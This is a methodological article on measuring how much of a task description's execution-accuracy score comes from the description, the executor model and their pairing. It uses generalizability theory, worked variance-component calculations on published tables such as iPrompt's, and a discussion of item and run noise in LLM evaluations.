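# How much of a task description's score comes from the description, the executor and their pairing

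## What does a task description's score measure?

A task description is a text in ordinary language, such as "write the plural of the word", that states what a task is or what a model has learned to do. People write them as instructions, or prompts, for language models, and language models now write them too. A short instruction takes less compute to run than a prompt with many examples, and people can read and dispute a plain sentence about what a model does.

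The usual way to test a task description is to give it to a language model (the executor) and count the correct answers. This score depends on both the description and the executor, so another executor may get a different score with the same description. To separate these effects, researchers can give many descriptions to many executors and split the variance of the scores into parts for the description, the executor and their pairing. The methods come from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational and psychological testing, where an essay's mark similarly depends on both the essay and the person marking it.

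### Instruction induction and execution accuracy

Instruction induction means working out an instruction from examples of its results. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the problem to *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022). In the 2022 experiment, a model sees five input-output pairs, such as "cat" and "cats". In the prompt, a friend has received an instruction and five inputs and written an output for each, and the model has to complete the sentence that states the instruction. The 24 tasks range from copying the first letter of a word to translation, sums, and rating how similar two sentences are. Each task has 100 different samples of five pairs, so a model writes 100 instructions per task, many of them alike. Human annotators got the same puzzle, and at least four out of five wrote a correct instruction in every task but one, so five pairs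 are usually enough to identify the task.

One way to grade generated instructions is to compare them with instructions that humans wrote. Honovich and colleagues did this with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, but found that an uninformative instruction such as "Write an output for every input" gets credit because it has the right format. They therefore proposed execution accuracy, which grades an instruction by carrying it out.

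1. Set aside input-output pairs that the writer of the instruction never sees, normally 100 per task.
2. Give the executor the instruction and one of these inputs, with no examples.
3. Compare its output with the correct one. For most tasks this is an exact match; for tasks with several good answers the check is looser, such as word overlap for rephrasing in formal English.
4. Average over the held-out pairs.

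For a description d, an executor e and N held-out pairs (xₙ, yₙ), the score is

S(d, e) = (1/N) · Σₙ match( e(d, xₙ), yₙ )

where e(d, xₙ) is what the executor outputs when its prompt holds d and xₙ. The executor appears in the formula as plainly as the description does. It tends to drop out of the notation that papers use. Xiao and colleagues, who train a model to write instructions, define its reward as a function of the instruction and the test set, while a separate frozen model that follows the instruction produces all the answers behind that reward.

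Honovich and colleagues (2022) always used the largest InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, as the executor. Instructions written by InstructGPT itself averaged 43.6 over the 24 tasks. Those written by people who had seen the same five pairs averaged 66.4, and those written by the original GPT-3, a model of the same size without that training, averaged 6.5. These scores are now dated, but it is still common for one model to write a set of instructions and execute all the sets being compared. Honovich and colleagues acknowledged that this might favour the model's own instructions, but defended their choice on the grounds that no other model followed instructions as well in preliminary trials. Their concern was reasonable. In a recent comparison on programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a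 model's own prompts brought larger gains than other models' prompts did.

To estimate how much the executor itself lowered the scores, they also ran a separate set of human instructions that they had checked by hand, and used the result as an approximate ceiling. If a correct instruction scores only 70 with this executor, a machine-written one that scores 65 has lost little. The ceiling is only approximate, since on some tasks the unchecked human instructions scored higher than the checked ones, probably because of variance in the executor. It accounts for effects the executor has on all instructions alike, but not for its effects on particular instructions, which were considerable.

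For pluralization, InstructGPT's most common instruction was to add an "s" to the end of each word, which is wrong for "box" and "life". The executor often wrote the correct plural anyway, including "lives", so a flawed description scored close to human level. For antonyms, by contrast, 60% of the instructions were "Reverse the input", which a charitable reader could take to mean reversing the meaning, but the executor spelled the words backwards. For turning active sentences into passive ones, GPT-3 often produced the useless phrase "The friend wrote the following output:". For some reason this prompted InstructGPT to rephrase the input in the passive, and GPT-3's instructions outscored InstructGPT's.

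A different executor might well have treated all three descriptions differently. Some faults come from the check on the answers instead. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) kept the metric and the executor and added a search in which a model proposes about 50 instructions, the executor tries them, and the top scorer is chosen. The chosen instructions averaged 0.810 on the middle half of the tasks, against 0.749 for the human ones. For the rhyming task, the search chose an instruction to capitalize the first letter of the word, which got a perfect score because the check accepts a word as a rhyme for itself. An instruction that asked for a rhyme got 0.55. Any executor that can capitalize a word would get the same result, so trying more executors would not expose the fault.

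A good score is weak evidence that a description is true. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built the rules themselves, so they could check directly whether a stated rule was true. They gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples and asked them to state the rule, which set out the attributes and levels that make a case positive. Applying the stated rules to new cases gave 50 to 63% correct, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then compared each stated rule with the real one across the possible inputs. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and rule type, no stated rule was equivalent to the true one. In the twelfth, where the stated rules had reached 63%, 6% of them were equivalent. The same models got 67 to 83% right when they answered from the examples without stating a rule.

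The executor also changes from one paper to the next. *GFlowPO* (2026) still uses the instruction-induction tasks, with Mistral-7B as the writer and Gemma-7B as the executor. Its averages and the 2022 averages come from different executors, so comparing them reveals little about which method writes better descriptions. *Work2Skill* (2026) keeps the single-model design by default. A model turns recordings of people at a computer into written guidance and then executes that guidance, though one experiment varies the pairing.

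### Simulatability

Research on explanations arrived at a very similar test. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes a model as simulatable to the extent that an observer, called the simulator, can predict its outputs. The simulator may be a person or another model. To test an explanation, researchers show it to the simulator and measure how well the simulator then predicts the explained model's outputs.

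In early studies, the simulators were people. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on human readers and found that only two clearly helped, each in one setting. Readers' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) focused on inputs other than the one being explained and allowed for cases where a reader cannot infer any answer. Human studies are slow and expensive, and language models now do much of this work, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as simulators.

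*ConSim* (2025) divides the test into three phases. The simulator first gets a description of the task and possibly a general explanation of the model. It then sees examples of the model's predictions, with or without explanations of the individual cases. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs on new inputs, and its accuracy is the simulatability score. This score has the same formula as S(d, e), with the explanation as d, the simulator as e, and the explained model's outputs in place of the correct answers yₙ.

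That last substitution matters because the explained model makes mistakes, and a good simulator has to reproduce them. A simulator that simply solves the task will match the model wherever the model is right, regardless of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their test cases so that the explained model was wrong on half of them. A simulator that solved every case correctly would therefore score 0.5. Simulators given only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanation, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Most of that score came from the simulator, just as the executor itself supplied "lives" when the instruction was to add an "s".

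### The score matrix

Because a score depends on both the description and the executor, we need to vary both. A score matrix has one row per description, one column per executor and a score in each cell. The smallest useful matrix is 2 × 2. The numbers below are invented, and for now we treat them as exact, with no noise from the choice of test words or from repeated runs. Description A is "write the plural of the word" and description B is "add an 's' to the word".

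| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Description B | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Mean | 85 | 55 | 70 |

The grand mean is 70. Description A averages 80 over the two executors, so its description effect is +10, and B's is −10. Executor 1 averages 85 over the two descriptions, so its executor effect is +15, and executor 2's is −15. Statisticians call these main effects, meaning effects averaged over the other factor.

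The interaction, or pairing effect, is what remains of a cell's score after subtracting the grand mean and the two main effects. For A with executor 1, those add up to 70 + 10 + 15 = 95, but the cell's score is 90, so the interaction is −5. It is +5 for A with executor 2, +5 for B with executor 1 and −5 for B with executor 2. A, the better wording, therefore scores 10 points higher than B with executor 1 and 30 points higher with executor 2. The gap is smaller with executor 1 because it guesses what the writer of B wanted, while executor 2 does as B says.

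Now suppose a researcher has only the first column, as in most published evaluations. A scores 90 and B scores 80. A is 5 points above the column mean of 85. Those 5 points are the sum of A's description effect and its interaction with executor 1, and the researcher can't tell how much comes from each. The next table shows three ways the second column could have turned out. In all three, the first column stays at 90 and 80, the grand mean at 70 and the executor effects at ±15.

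| Executor 2's scores for A and B | Description effect of A | Interaction of A with executor 1 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 40 | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| 60 and 50 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 50 and 60 | 0 | +5 | +5 |

In the middle row A is better than B by the same margin everywhere, and the single column happened to tell the truth. In the bottom row neither description is better on average. A suits executor 1, B suits executor 2, and the researcher who saw only executor 1 would have published a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Testing on 1,000 words instead of 100 would not help, as it would only fix the 90 and the 80 more precisely. Nor would a third description in the same column. The missing information is in other columns. (A single row has the mirror-image problem: one prompt given to twenty models cannot separate a model's general ability from its luck with that prompt.)

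Real matrices can be very lopsided. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) had three models write the instructions for a tenth of its benchmark and two models carry them out. The success rates were:

| Writer of the instructions | Gemini-3-Flash as executor | GPT-5-mini as executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.04 | 12.58 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 55.52 | 10.71 |
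| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.86 | 11.04 |

The two executors' scores differ by 44 points when averaged over the writers, while the three writers' scores are within one point of each other when averaged over the executors. No pairing of writer and executor scores more than about one point away from what those averages predict. Each writer was scored on a whole set of instructions, so differences between single instructions could have cancelled out. The writers also wrote instructions for an existing benchmark, which probably leaves less room for a wrong description than guessing a rule from five examples does.

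In a larger matrix, the same subtractions yield many effects of each kind. The variances of these effects, once corrected for noise, show how much of the variation in scores comes from the descriptions, the executors and their pairing. If the descriptions' share is large, a ranking of descriptions should mostly survive a change of executor. Executor effects raise or lower whole columns, so they leave rankings within a column unchanged but distort comparisons between papers that used different models. A large pairing share matters little to a team that will only ever run one model, since only that model's column is relevant to them, but it undermines any claim that one description is better than another regardless of executor.

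## How is a table of scores split into the three effects?

A table with four descriptions and four executors yields four description effects, four executor effects and sixteen interactions. To compare the three kinds of effect, we need one number for each. Each number must also allow for luck, since a description may look good only because of the executors that happened to be in the table. Generalizability theory is a standard way to do this. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser set it out in *Theory of Generalizability* (1963).

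Until then, testers had mostly relied on classical test theory, which treats a score as the sum of a true score and a single error term. An essay may get a low mark because the marker is strict with everyone, because the topic did not suit the pupil, or because this marker dislikes this pupil's style. Classical theory combines all three in the error term. Cronbach and his co-authors separated them with analysis of variance, a method that goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s.

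Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the essentials of the theory to technical reports of 1960 and 1961, which became three journal articles. Most researchers date the theory from its full treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a book by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), according to Brennan and Liao (2020) in *Generalizability Theory References*. The equations below follow the version by Robert Brennan, a measurement specialist at the University of Iowa who has written about the theory since the 1970s. He points out that the theory is used to estimate how large each variance is, not to test for significance. This suits our question because with enough test items almost any two descriptions will differ significantly, and we still wouldn't know whether the difference matters compared with the effect of changing the executor.

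### Descriptions in the place of people

In a writing test, people write essays and raters mark them. The people are the objects of measurement, which the test is meant to tell apart. The raters form a facet, which *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module by Brennan, defines as a set of similar conditions of measurement. Here, descriptions take the place of the people and executors take the place of the raters. A weak executor lowers every description's score, just as a strict rater lowers every person's score. An executor that does unusually well with certain descriptions is like a rater who favors certain people.

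The comparison with raters is a little off, since a rater judges finished work and an executor does the work. An interviewer may be a better match. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The interaction between survivors and interviewers was almost as large, at 1.82, while the interaction between survivors and raters was only 0.27. What a survivor revealed depended heavily on who was asking, and much less on who read the result. (With only two interviewers, these figures are rough.)

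The arithmetic doesn't require descriptions to be the objects of measurement. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, puts models in the role of people, as the objects of measurement, and treats benchmark questions as the facet. The equations are the same except that the letters are swapped.

### The model

For description d and executor e, the model of a single score is

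y_de = μ + D_d + E_e + (DE)_de + ε_de

Here μ is the grand mean over every description and executor of interest, including untested ones. D_d is description d's mean over all those executors minus μ, and E_e is executor e's mean over all those descriptions minus μ. (DE)_de is what the pairing adds to the pair's expected score beyond μ, D_d and E_e. The error, ε_de, is the part of the score that would change if someone scored the same pair again with other test items or another run.

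These definitions refer to larger sets of descriptions and executors than those in the table, so the effects are random effects in the statistical sense. The model treats the descriptions as a random draw from a population of descriptions, and the executors as a random draw from what the theory calls a universe of executors. Brennan concedes that this is rarely, if ever, literally true but defends it as a useful idealization. The assumption is somewhat hard to accept for language models, because researchers usually pick whichever models they can get.

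Because each effect is a deviation from a mean, the effects average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other. Their variances therefore add up:

σ²(y) = σ²_D + σ²_E + σ²_DE + σ²_ε

The split does not require the scores to be normally distributed. In a noise-free table with a row for every description and a column for every executor, the variance of the row means would be σ²_D and the variance of the column means would be σ²_E. The variance left after subtracting the row and column effects from every cell would be σ²_DE. These variances apply to single scores, each from one description with one executor, not to averages over several executors.

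A real table usually has one score per cell, so no calculation on the table can separate (DE)_de from ε_de. Separating them requires repeated scores for the same pair or the scores of the individual test items. Without either, the table gives only their combined residual variance, σ²_res = σ²_DE + σ²_ε.

### From sums of squares to variance components

Let n_D be the number of descriptions and n_E the number of executors. Write ȳ_d for a description's mean over the executors in the table, ȳ_e for an executor's mean over the descriptions, and ȳ for the mean of all cells. Three sums of squares then divide up the total variation in the table:

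SS_D = n_E · Σ_d (ȳ_d − ȳ)²

SS_E = n_D · Σ_e (ȳ_e − ȳ)²

SS_DE = Σ_d Σ_e (y_de − ȳ_d − ȳ_e + ȳ)²

Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary freely, gives a mean square. The next table lists the expected value of each mean square and the estimator that follows from it.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
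| Description | n_D − 1 | σ²_res + n_E · σ²_D | σ²_D = (MS_D − MS_DE) / n_E |
| Executor | n_E − 1 | σ²_res + n_D · σ²_E | σ²_E = (MS_E − MS_DE) / n_D |
| Residual | (n_D − 1)(n_E − 1) | σ²_res | σ²_res = MS_DE |

A description's mean score over n_E executors is the sum of μ, its own effect D_d, the average executor effect and the average of n_E residuals. The average executor effect is the same for every description, because the same executors ran them all, so it does not affect the differences between means. The expected variance of these means is therefore σ²_D + σ²_res / n_E. The mean square for descriptions, MS_D, is n_E times the variance of the means, so its expected value is n_E · σ²_D + σ²_res. Subtracting σ²_res and dividing by n_E gives σ²_D.

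In the invented table from the previous section, descriptions A and B averaged 80 and 60, and all four interactions were 5 points in size. MS_D is 400 and MS_DE is 100, so the estimate of σ²_D is (400 − 100) / 2 = 150. The plain variance of 80 and 60 is 200, so the correction removes a quarter of it. Because we assumed the table had no noise, the whole correction is for interaction. Part of the 20-point gap between A and B comes from these two executors, and another pair of executors would have given a different gap.

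### Negative estimates and restricted maximum likelihood

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance is always zero or more. In the version of the same table where A scores 90 and 50 and B scores 80 and 60, both descriptions average 70, so MS_D is 0. MS_DE is still 100, so the estimate of σ²_D is (0 − 100) / 2 = −50.

This happens with the real scores from the household-device benchmark in the previous section. The three writers' averages differed less than the residuals would suggest. The estimated component is about −0.5 for the writers, 984 for the two executors and 1.5 for the residual.

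A negative estimate is usually due to chance. If the true σ²_D is zero and the scores are normally distributed, a 4 × 4 table gives a negative estimate slightly more than half the time. A small negative estimate therefore means that the table contains no sign of a difference between the descriptions. As Shavelson and Webb note, a negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong for the data. For example, if a researcher replaces the scores with ranks within each executor's column, every column has the same mean, so MS_E is exactly zero and the estimate of σ²_E is negative however many executors there are.

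Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero, and most people do this. But negative estimates balance overestimates from other tables, so an average over many studies that replaced them with zero will be too high. It is better to report the negative estimate next to the zero.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is another way to estimate the components and a common default in software for models with random effects. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates are the component values that make the observed scores most probable. They tend to be too low because the method treats the estimated mean as the true mean. REML corrects this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects a sample variance. In a complete table with no negative estimates, REML and the mean squares give the same results.

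REML's main advantage is that it can handle missing scores, whereas the formulas above need a score in every cell. If a company withdraws a model halfway through a study, some cells stay empty, but REML can still use the rest. It also keeps the components at or above zero, and re-estimates the others when one of them hits that limit. In the household-device table, it would set the writers' component to zero and use the small differences between writers to help estimate the residual, which would fall from 1.5 to about 0.9. However, REML normally assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, while the mean-square estimators do not. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the mean-square approach as the method that needs the least computation but is also the crudest, and discusses Bayesian methods that return a range of plausible values for each component. These ranges will be wide if the table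 is small.

### A table worked by hand

*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few papers to publish a table of descriptions and executors that is both complete and small enough to work through by hand. It presents a method, also called iPrompt, for making a model describe the pattern in a set of examples. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, is given some input-output pairs and proposes several short prompts. The method ranks the prompts by the probability GPT-J assigns to the correct outputs after each one. It then cuts the best prompts off at a random word, has GPT-J write new endings, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

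The researchers then gave the finished prompts to other models. Their mathematics collection has ten tasks, such as adding two numbers, returning the larger of two numbers and finding a number in the Fibonacci sequence. They compared four conditions:

- The correct prompt is a plain human instruction, such as "Return the sum of the inputs".
- The iPrompt condition uses GPT-J's own best description. For addition this was "Create a function named 'sum", which breaks off there because of a limit of six tokens (words or pieces of words).
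- AutoPrompt is an older method that swaps words one at a time, guided by the model's gradients, with no requirement that the result be readable. Its prompt for addition included "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish".
- In the last condition there is no prompt at all.

The four executors were GPT-J itself, OPT (6.7 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and the text-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 (175 billion). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the correct one exactly. The table shows the executors' accuracies in per cent, with the means and effects added.

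| | GPT-J | OPT | GPT-NeoX | GPT-3 | Mean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 54.0 | 12.7 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 54.70 | +17.69 |
| iPrompt | 51.5 | 19.3 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 46.83 | +9.81 |
| AutoPrompt | 41.6 | 18.9 | 23.2 | 40.8 | 31.13 | −5.89 |
| No prompt | 16.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 15.40 | −21.61 |
| Mean | 40.85 | 14.83 | 40.55 | 51.83 | 37.01 | |
| Effect | +3.84 | −22.19 | +3.54 | +14.81 | | |

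The calculation from here on is new, because Singh and colleagues did not split the variance. The squares of the four description effects add up to 910.9. Each effect applies to four cells, so SS_D = 4 × 910.9 ≈ 3,644. The squared executor effects add up to 738.9, so SS_E = 4 × 738.9 ≈ 2,956.

The residuals are calculated with the same subtraction as the interactions in the invented table. For the correct prompt with OPT, the residual is 12.7 − (37.01 + 17.69 − 22.19) = −19.8.

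| Residual | GPT-J | OPT | GPT-NeoX | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | −4.5 | −19.8 | +17.9 | +6.5 |
| iPrompt | +0.8 | −5.3 | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| AutoPrompt | +6.6 | +10.0 | −11.5 | −5.1 |
| No prompt | −2.9 | +15.2 | −10.4 | −1.8 |

Squared and added up, the sixteen residuals give SS_DE ≈ 1,473. There are 3 degrees of freedom for descriptions, 3 for executors and 9 for the residual, and the remaining steps are short:

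- MS_D = 3,644 / 3 ≈ 1,215, MS_E = 2,956 / 3 ≈ 985, and MS_DE = 1,473 / 9 ≈ 164.
- σ²_D = (1,215 − 164) / 4 ≈ 263.
- σ²_E = (985 − 164) / 4 ≈ 205.
- σ²_res ≈ 164.

The components add up to about 632. Descriptions account for 42% of that, executors for 33% and the residual for 26% (these add up to 101% because of rounding). The square root of each component gives the size of a typical effect in points of accuracy, which is about 16 for descriptions, 14 for executors and 13 for the residual. With only one executor, more than a third of the variance between descriptions would come from the residual.

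Almost half of the residual sum of squares comes from two cells, the correct prompt with OPT and the correct prompt with GPT-NeoX. OPT is poor at these tasks with every prompt, scoring only 8.4 to 19.3, while GPT-NeoX scores from 8.5 to 76.1. Singh and colleagues found something similar when they filled the blank in "Return the ____ of the inputs" with different words and tested each version on four models. No wording worked for the two small models, while GPT-J and GPT-3 were accurate only with the word that fitted the task. When an executor can't do the task, good and bad descriptions score alike, and this shows up as interaction.

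Some of the interaction may also arise because the scores are percentages, which can't fall below zero. For OPT with no prompt, the grand mean plus the two effects is −6.8%, so that cell's residual had to be positive.

The split is also very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated components the Achilles heel of the theory, and give a formula for it. The sampling variance of an estimated component is about

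(2 / c²) · Σ (MS² / df)

where c is the number that the estimator divides by, and the sum runs over the mean squares in the estimator. For σ²_D, this is (2 / 16) × (1,215² / 3 + 164² / 9), or about 61,800. The square root is the standard error, about 249, for an estimate of 263. For σ²_E the standard error is 202, for an estimate of 205. The formula assumes normally distributed effects and is only approximate in a table this small, but the message is clear enough. Four prompts and four models can't establish that descriptions matter more than executors.

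The 42% also applies to methods of producing descriptions rather than to single descriptions, because every cell is an average over ten tasks and each row uses a different text for each task. The texts within a row vary in quality. Only 60% of iPrompt's top prompts for these tasks, for example, contained a keyword that named the right operation. Averaging hides such differences. If a row's text suits an executor on one task but its text for another task suits that executor poorly, the two effects cancel out in the cell. If such effects are independent from task to task, averaging over ten tasks cuts their variance to a tenth. A table of single descriptions might well have a much larger interaction.

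Four of the ten tasks have only ten examples each, so if the tasks count equally, one extra correct answer in any of those four would move a cell by a full point. Finally, all four executors date from 2022 or earlier. Current models would probably get nearly all of these sums right with a correct prompt, so scores would vary much less between executors.

### Why the shares differ from η²

Many papers report a simpler figure, η² (eta squared), which is a source's share of the total sum of squares. The total in this table is 8,072, and the two kinds of share differ.

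| Source | Sum of squares | η² | Variance component | Share of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 3,644 | 45% | 263 | 42% |
| Executor | 2,956 | 37% | 205 | 33% |
| Residual | 1,473 | 18% | 164 | 26% |

η² makes the residual look smaller and the main effects larger. The description means have a variance of 304 in this table. But each of them is an average over only four executors and therefore carries a quarter of the residual variance, which is 41. Subtracting it leaves 263. η² skips that step and counts the 41 as a description effect. The Stanford AIMS Lab shows the same error in a simulation of models with known abilities. The plain variance of the estimated abilities was too high, and the excess was the average squared standard error of the estimates.

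The error gets worse in lopsided tables. Suppose the scores are pure noise. In a 4 × 4 table, descriptions have 3 of the 15 degrees of freedom, so their η² averages 20%. With 100 descriptions and two executors, they have 99 of the 199, and their η² averages about 50%. The estimate of σ²_D averages zero in both cases if negative estimates are kept.

η² is still a fair description of the particular table that it comes from. It is a poor guide to what would happen with other executors, and it makes studies of different sizes hard to compare.

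### A share depends on what is in the table

The "no prompt" condition was the experiment's baseline, not really a task description, and it has the lowest mean by a wide margin. Without it, the table has three rows and four columns. The sums of squares become 1,152 for descriptions (2 degrees of freedom), 3,158 for executors (3) and 1,004 for the residual (6). The next table gives the components with and without that row, along with two other variations.

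| What the table includes | Description | Executor | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions and executors | 263 (42%) | 205 (33%) | 164 (26%) |
| Without "no prompt" | 102 (18%) | 295 (52%) | 167 (30%) |
| Only the correct prompt and iPrompt | 12 (2%) | 547 (86%) | 78 (12%) |
| All conditions, without OPT | 481 (83%) | 22 (4%) | 79 (14%) |

Dropping one row cuts the descriptions' share from 42% to 18% and leaves executors with more than half, even though the remaining scores are unchanged. The residual component barely changes, from 164 to 167, but the description component shrinks because the dropped row was the most extreme description. Dropping AutoPrompt's word salad as well leaves only the two readable kinds of prompt and cuts the descriptions' share to 2%. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single difference between two means, but this comparison is the closest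 to the choice people usually face between several sensible wordings.

The same thing happens with executors. OPT is the only one of the four that does badly throughout, and without it the executors' share falls from 33% to 4%. Someone who had tested only GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3 would have concluded that the score depends almost entirely on the prompt.

A statement like "42% of the variance is due to the description" is incomplete unless it specifies which descriptions and executors it covers. A researcher can raise the descriptions' share by including nonsense prompts, or the executors' share by including a very weak model. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, since nonsense prompts belong in the population if users write them. Brennan makes the same point about raters. One investigator may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another is interested in high-school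 teachers, and the variance components estimated for one may be of little use to the other.

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining data patterns in natural language with language models*, the published version of the paper, that a prompt's accuracy with other models can indicate how well it captures the pattern in the data. They take iPrompt's larger lead over AutoPrompt with bigger models as a sign that fluent prompts generalize better. The lead is 31 points with GPT-NeoX and 21 with GPT-3, but 10 with GPT-J and less than half a point with OPT. This is a claim about the interaction between description and executor, and it rests on four models. Two of them are nearly the same size, yet their accuracy with iPrompt's descriptions differs by more than 30 points.

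Removing the "no prompt" row has a smaller effect in the paper's second block of scores, which covers the same conditions and executors on ten language tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Accuracy was low, and only the correct prompt averaged above 10%. The shares are 49% for descriptions, 12% for executors and 39% for the residual. Without the "no prompt" condition, they are 49%, 14% and 36%. That condition was no longer the extreme case, because it averaged 5.4% while AutoPrompt's strings averaged 3.7%.

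## How can a real pairing effect be told apart from noise?

In Singh and colleagues' table of four prompts and four models, 26% of the variance went to the residual, and with one score per pair we can't tell how much of that was noise. GPT-NeoX did unusually well with the correct prompts. It might do so again on other sums, or it might have been lucky with the ones it got. To find out, we have to measure the same pairs again, on either the same test items or new ones. The two methods remove different kinds of noise.

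In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, padding and paraphrases to benchmark questions and estimated that such changes account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. They ran each version only once, so some answers might have changed even if the question had not. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound.

### Luck with items and luck with answers

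Suppose an executor with a given description answers a randomly chosen test item correctly with probability p. Its score on n items then has the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n. With 100 items and p = 0.5, the variance is 0.0025, so the standard deviation is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Two equally good descriptions, tested on separate sets of 100 items, would differ by 5 points or more about half the time.

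This variance has two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for both parts when a model answers each of n items k times:

Var(score) = σ²/n + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/(nk)

Each item has its own probability of a correct answer, and σ² is the variance of these probabilities. With one answer per item (k = 1), the two parts add up to the binomial variance.

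The same 5 points can therefore have different causes. If the executor always gets the same half of the items right and the other half wrong, σ² is 0.25 and all the noise comes from the choice of items. A second run on those items would give exactly the same score, even if the choice was unlucky. If the executor has a 50% chance of getting each item right, σ² is 0 and averaging over more runs would shrink the noise toward zero.

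Real evaluations fall in between, and the mix depends partly on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. When two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores usually contains more prediction noise than data noise, so extra runs are often worthwhile.

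A good way to measure prediction noise is to run the test several times, calculate the variance between runs for each question, and average over the questions. People often take the standard deviation of the total scores instead, which wastes most of the information. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the total-score estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

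### Noise at temperature zero

Some prediction noise remains even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone and in a batch if the two best candidates have nearly the same score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this because, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the random draws but not the numerical differences.

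Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes a model's attention, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Scores usually move less, since a different text often contains the same answer. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The problem is probably smaller for short answers such as a plural noun, where the model is usually almost certain of the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

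Measuring this noise is safer than assuming it is small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) runs the same tests under 12 runtime configurations, with the model always picking the most probable token, and takes the standard deviation of the accuracies.

The repeats also have to be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine language models grade the outputs of dozens of systems, with three gradings of each output. At first, an intermediate service returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the noise between runs appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response.

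### When every pair gets the same items

Subtracting p(1 − p)/n from the residual component would leave the interaction if every pair had its own random set of items. But all pairs in a score matrix usually get the same items. If the 100 test words happen to include many irregular plurals, all the scores may fall together without making any pairing look better than another.

The model from the previous section needs two more facets, items and runs. For description d, executor e, item i and run r, the score of a single answer is

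y_deir = μ + D_d + E_e + I_i + (DE)_de + (DI)_di + (EI)_ei + (DEI)_dei + ε_deir

The new terms are:

- I_i is how easy the item is in general.
- (DI)_di is how well the description suits the item, whoever executes it. "Add an 's'" suits "cat" better than "box".
- (EI)_ei is how well the executor handles the item with any description. One executor may know the plural of "ox" when others don't.
- (DEI)_dei is what the particular combination of all three adds, such as an executor that follows "add an 's'" literally for "life" but not for "box".
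- ε_deir is what changes from run to run. For right-or-wrong answers, the Stanford AIMS Lab derives its variance as the average of P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer for that combination.

The score in a cell is an average over n_I items and n_R runs. To find the interaction, we subtract the row and column effects. The average of I_i is the same in every cell, so it cancels. The average of (DI)_di is the same all along a row, and the average of (EI)_ei is the same all down a column, so these cancel too. The expected residual mean square is therefore

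E(MS_DE) = σ²_DE + σ²_DEI/n_I + σ²_ε/(n_I · n_R)

The binomial variance of a cell also includes σ²_I, σ²_DI and σ²_EI, each divided by n_I. The residual doesn't contain these three terms, so subtracting the binomial variance from it would subtract too much.

Two of those terms still affect the estimates of the main effects. The previous section's estimate of σ²_D includes σ²_DI/n_I, since some descriptions look good only because these items suited them. The estimate of σ²_E includes σ²_EI/n_I for the same reason.

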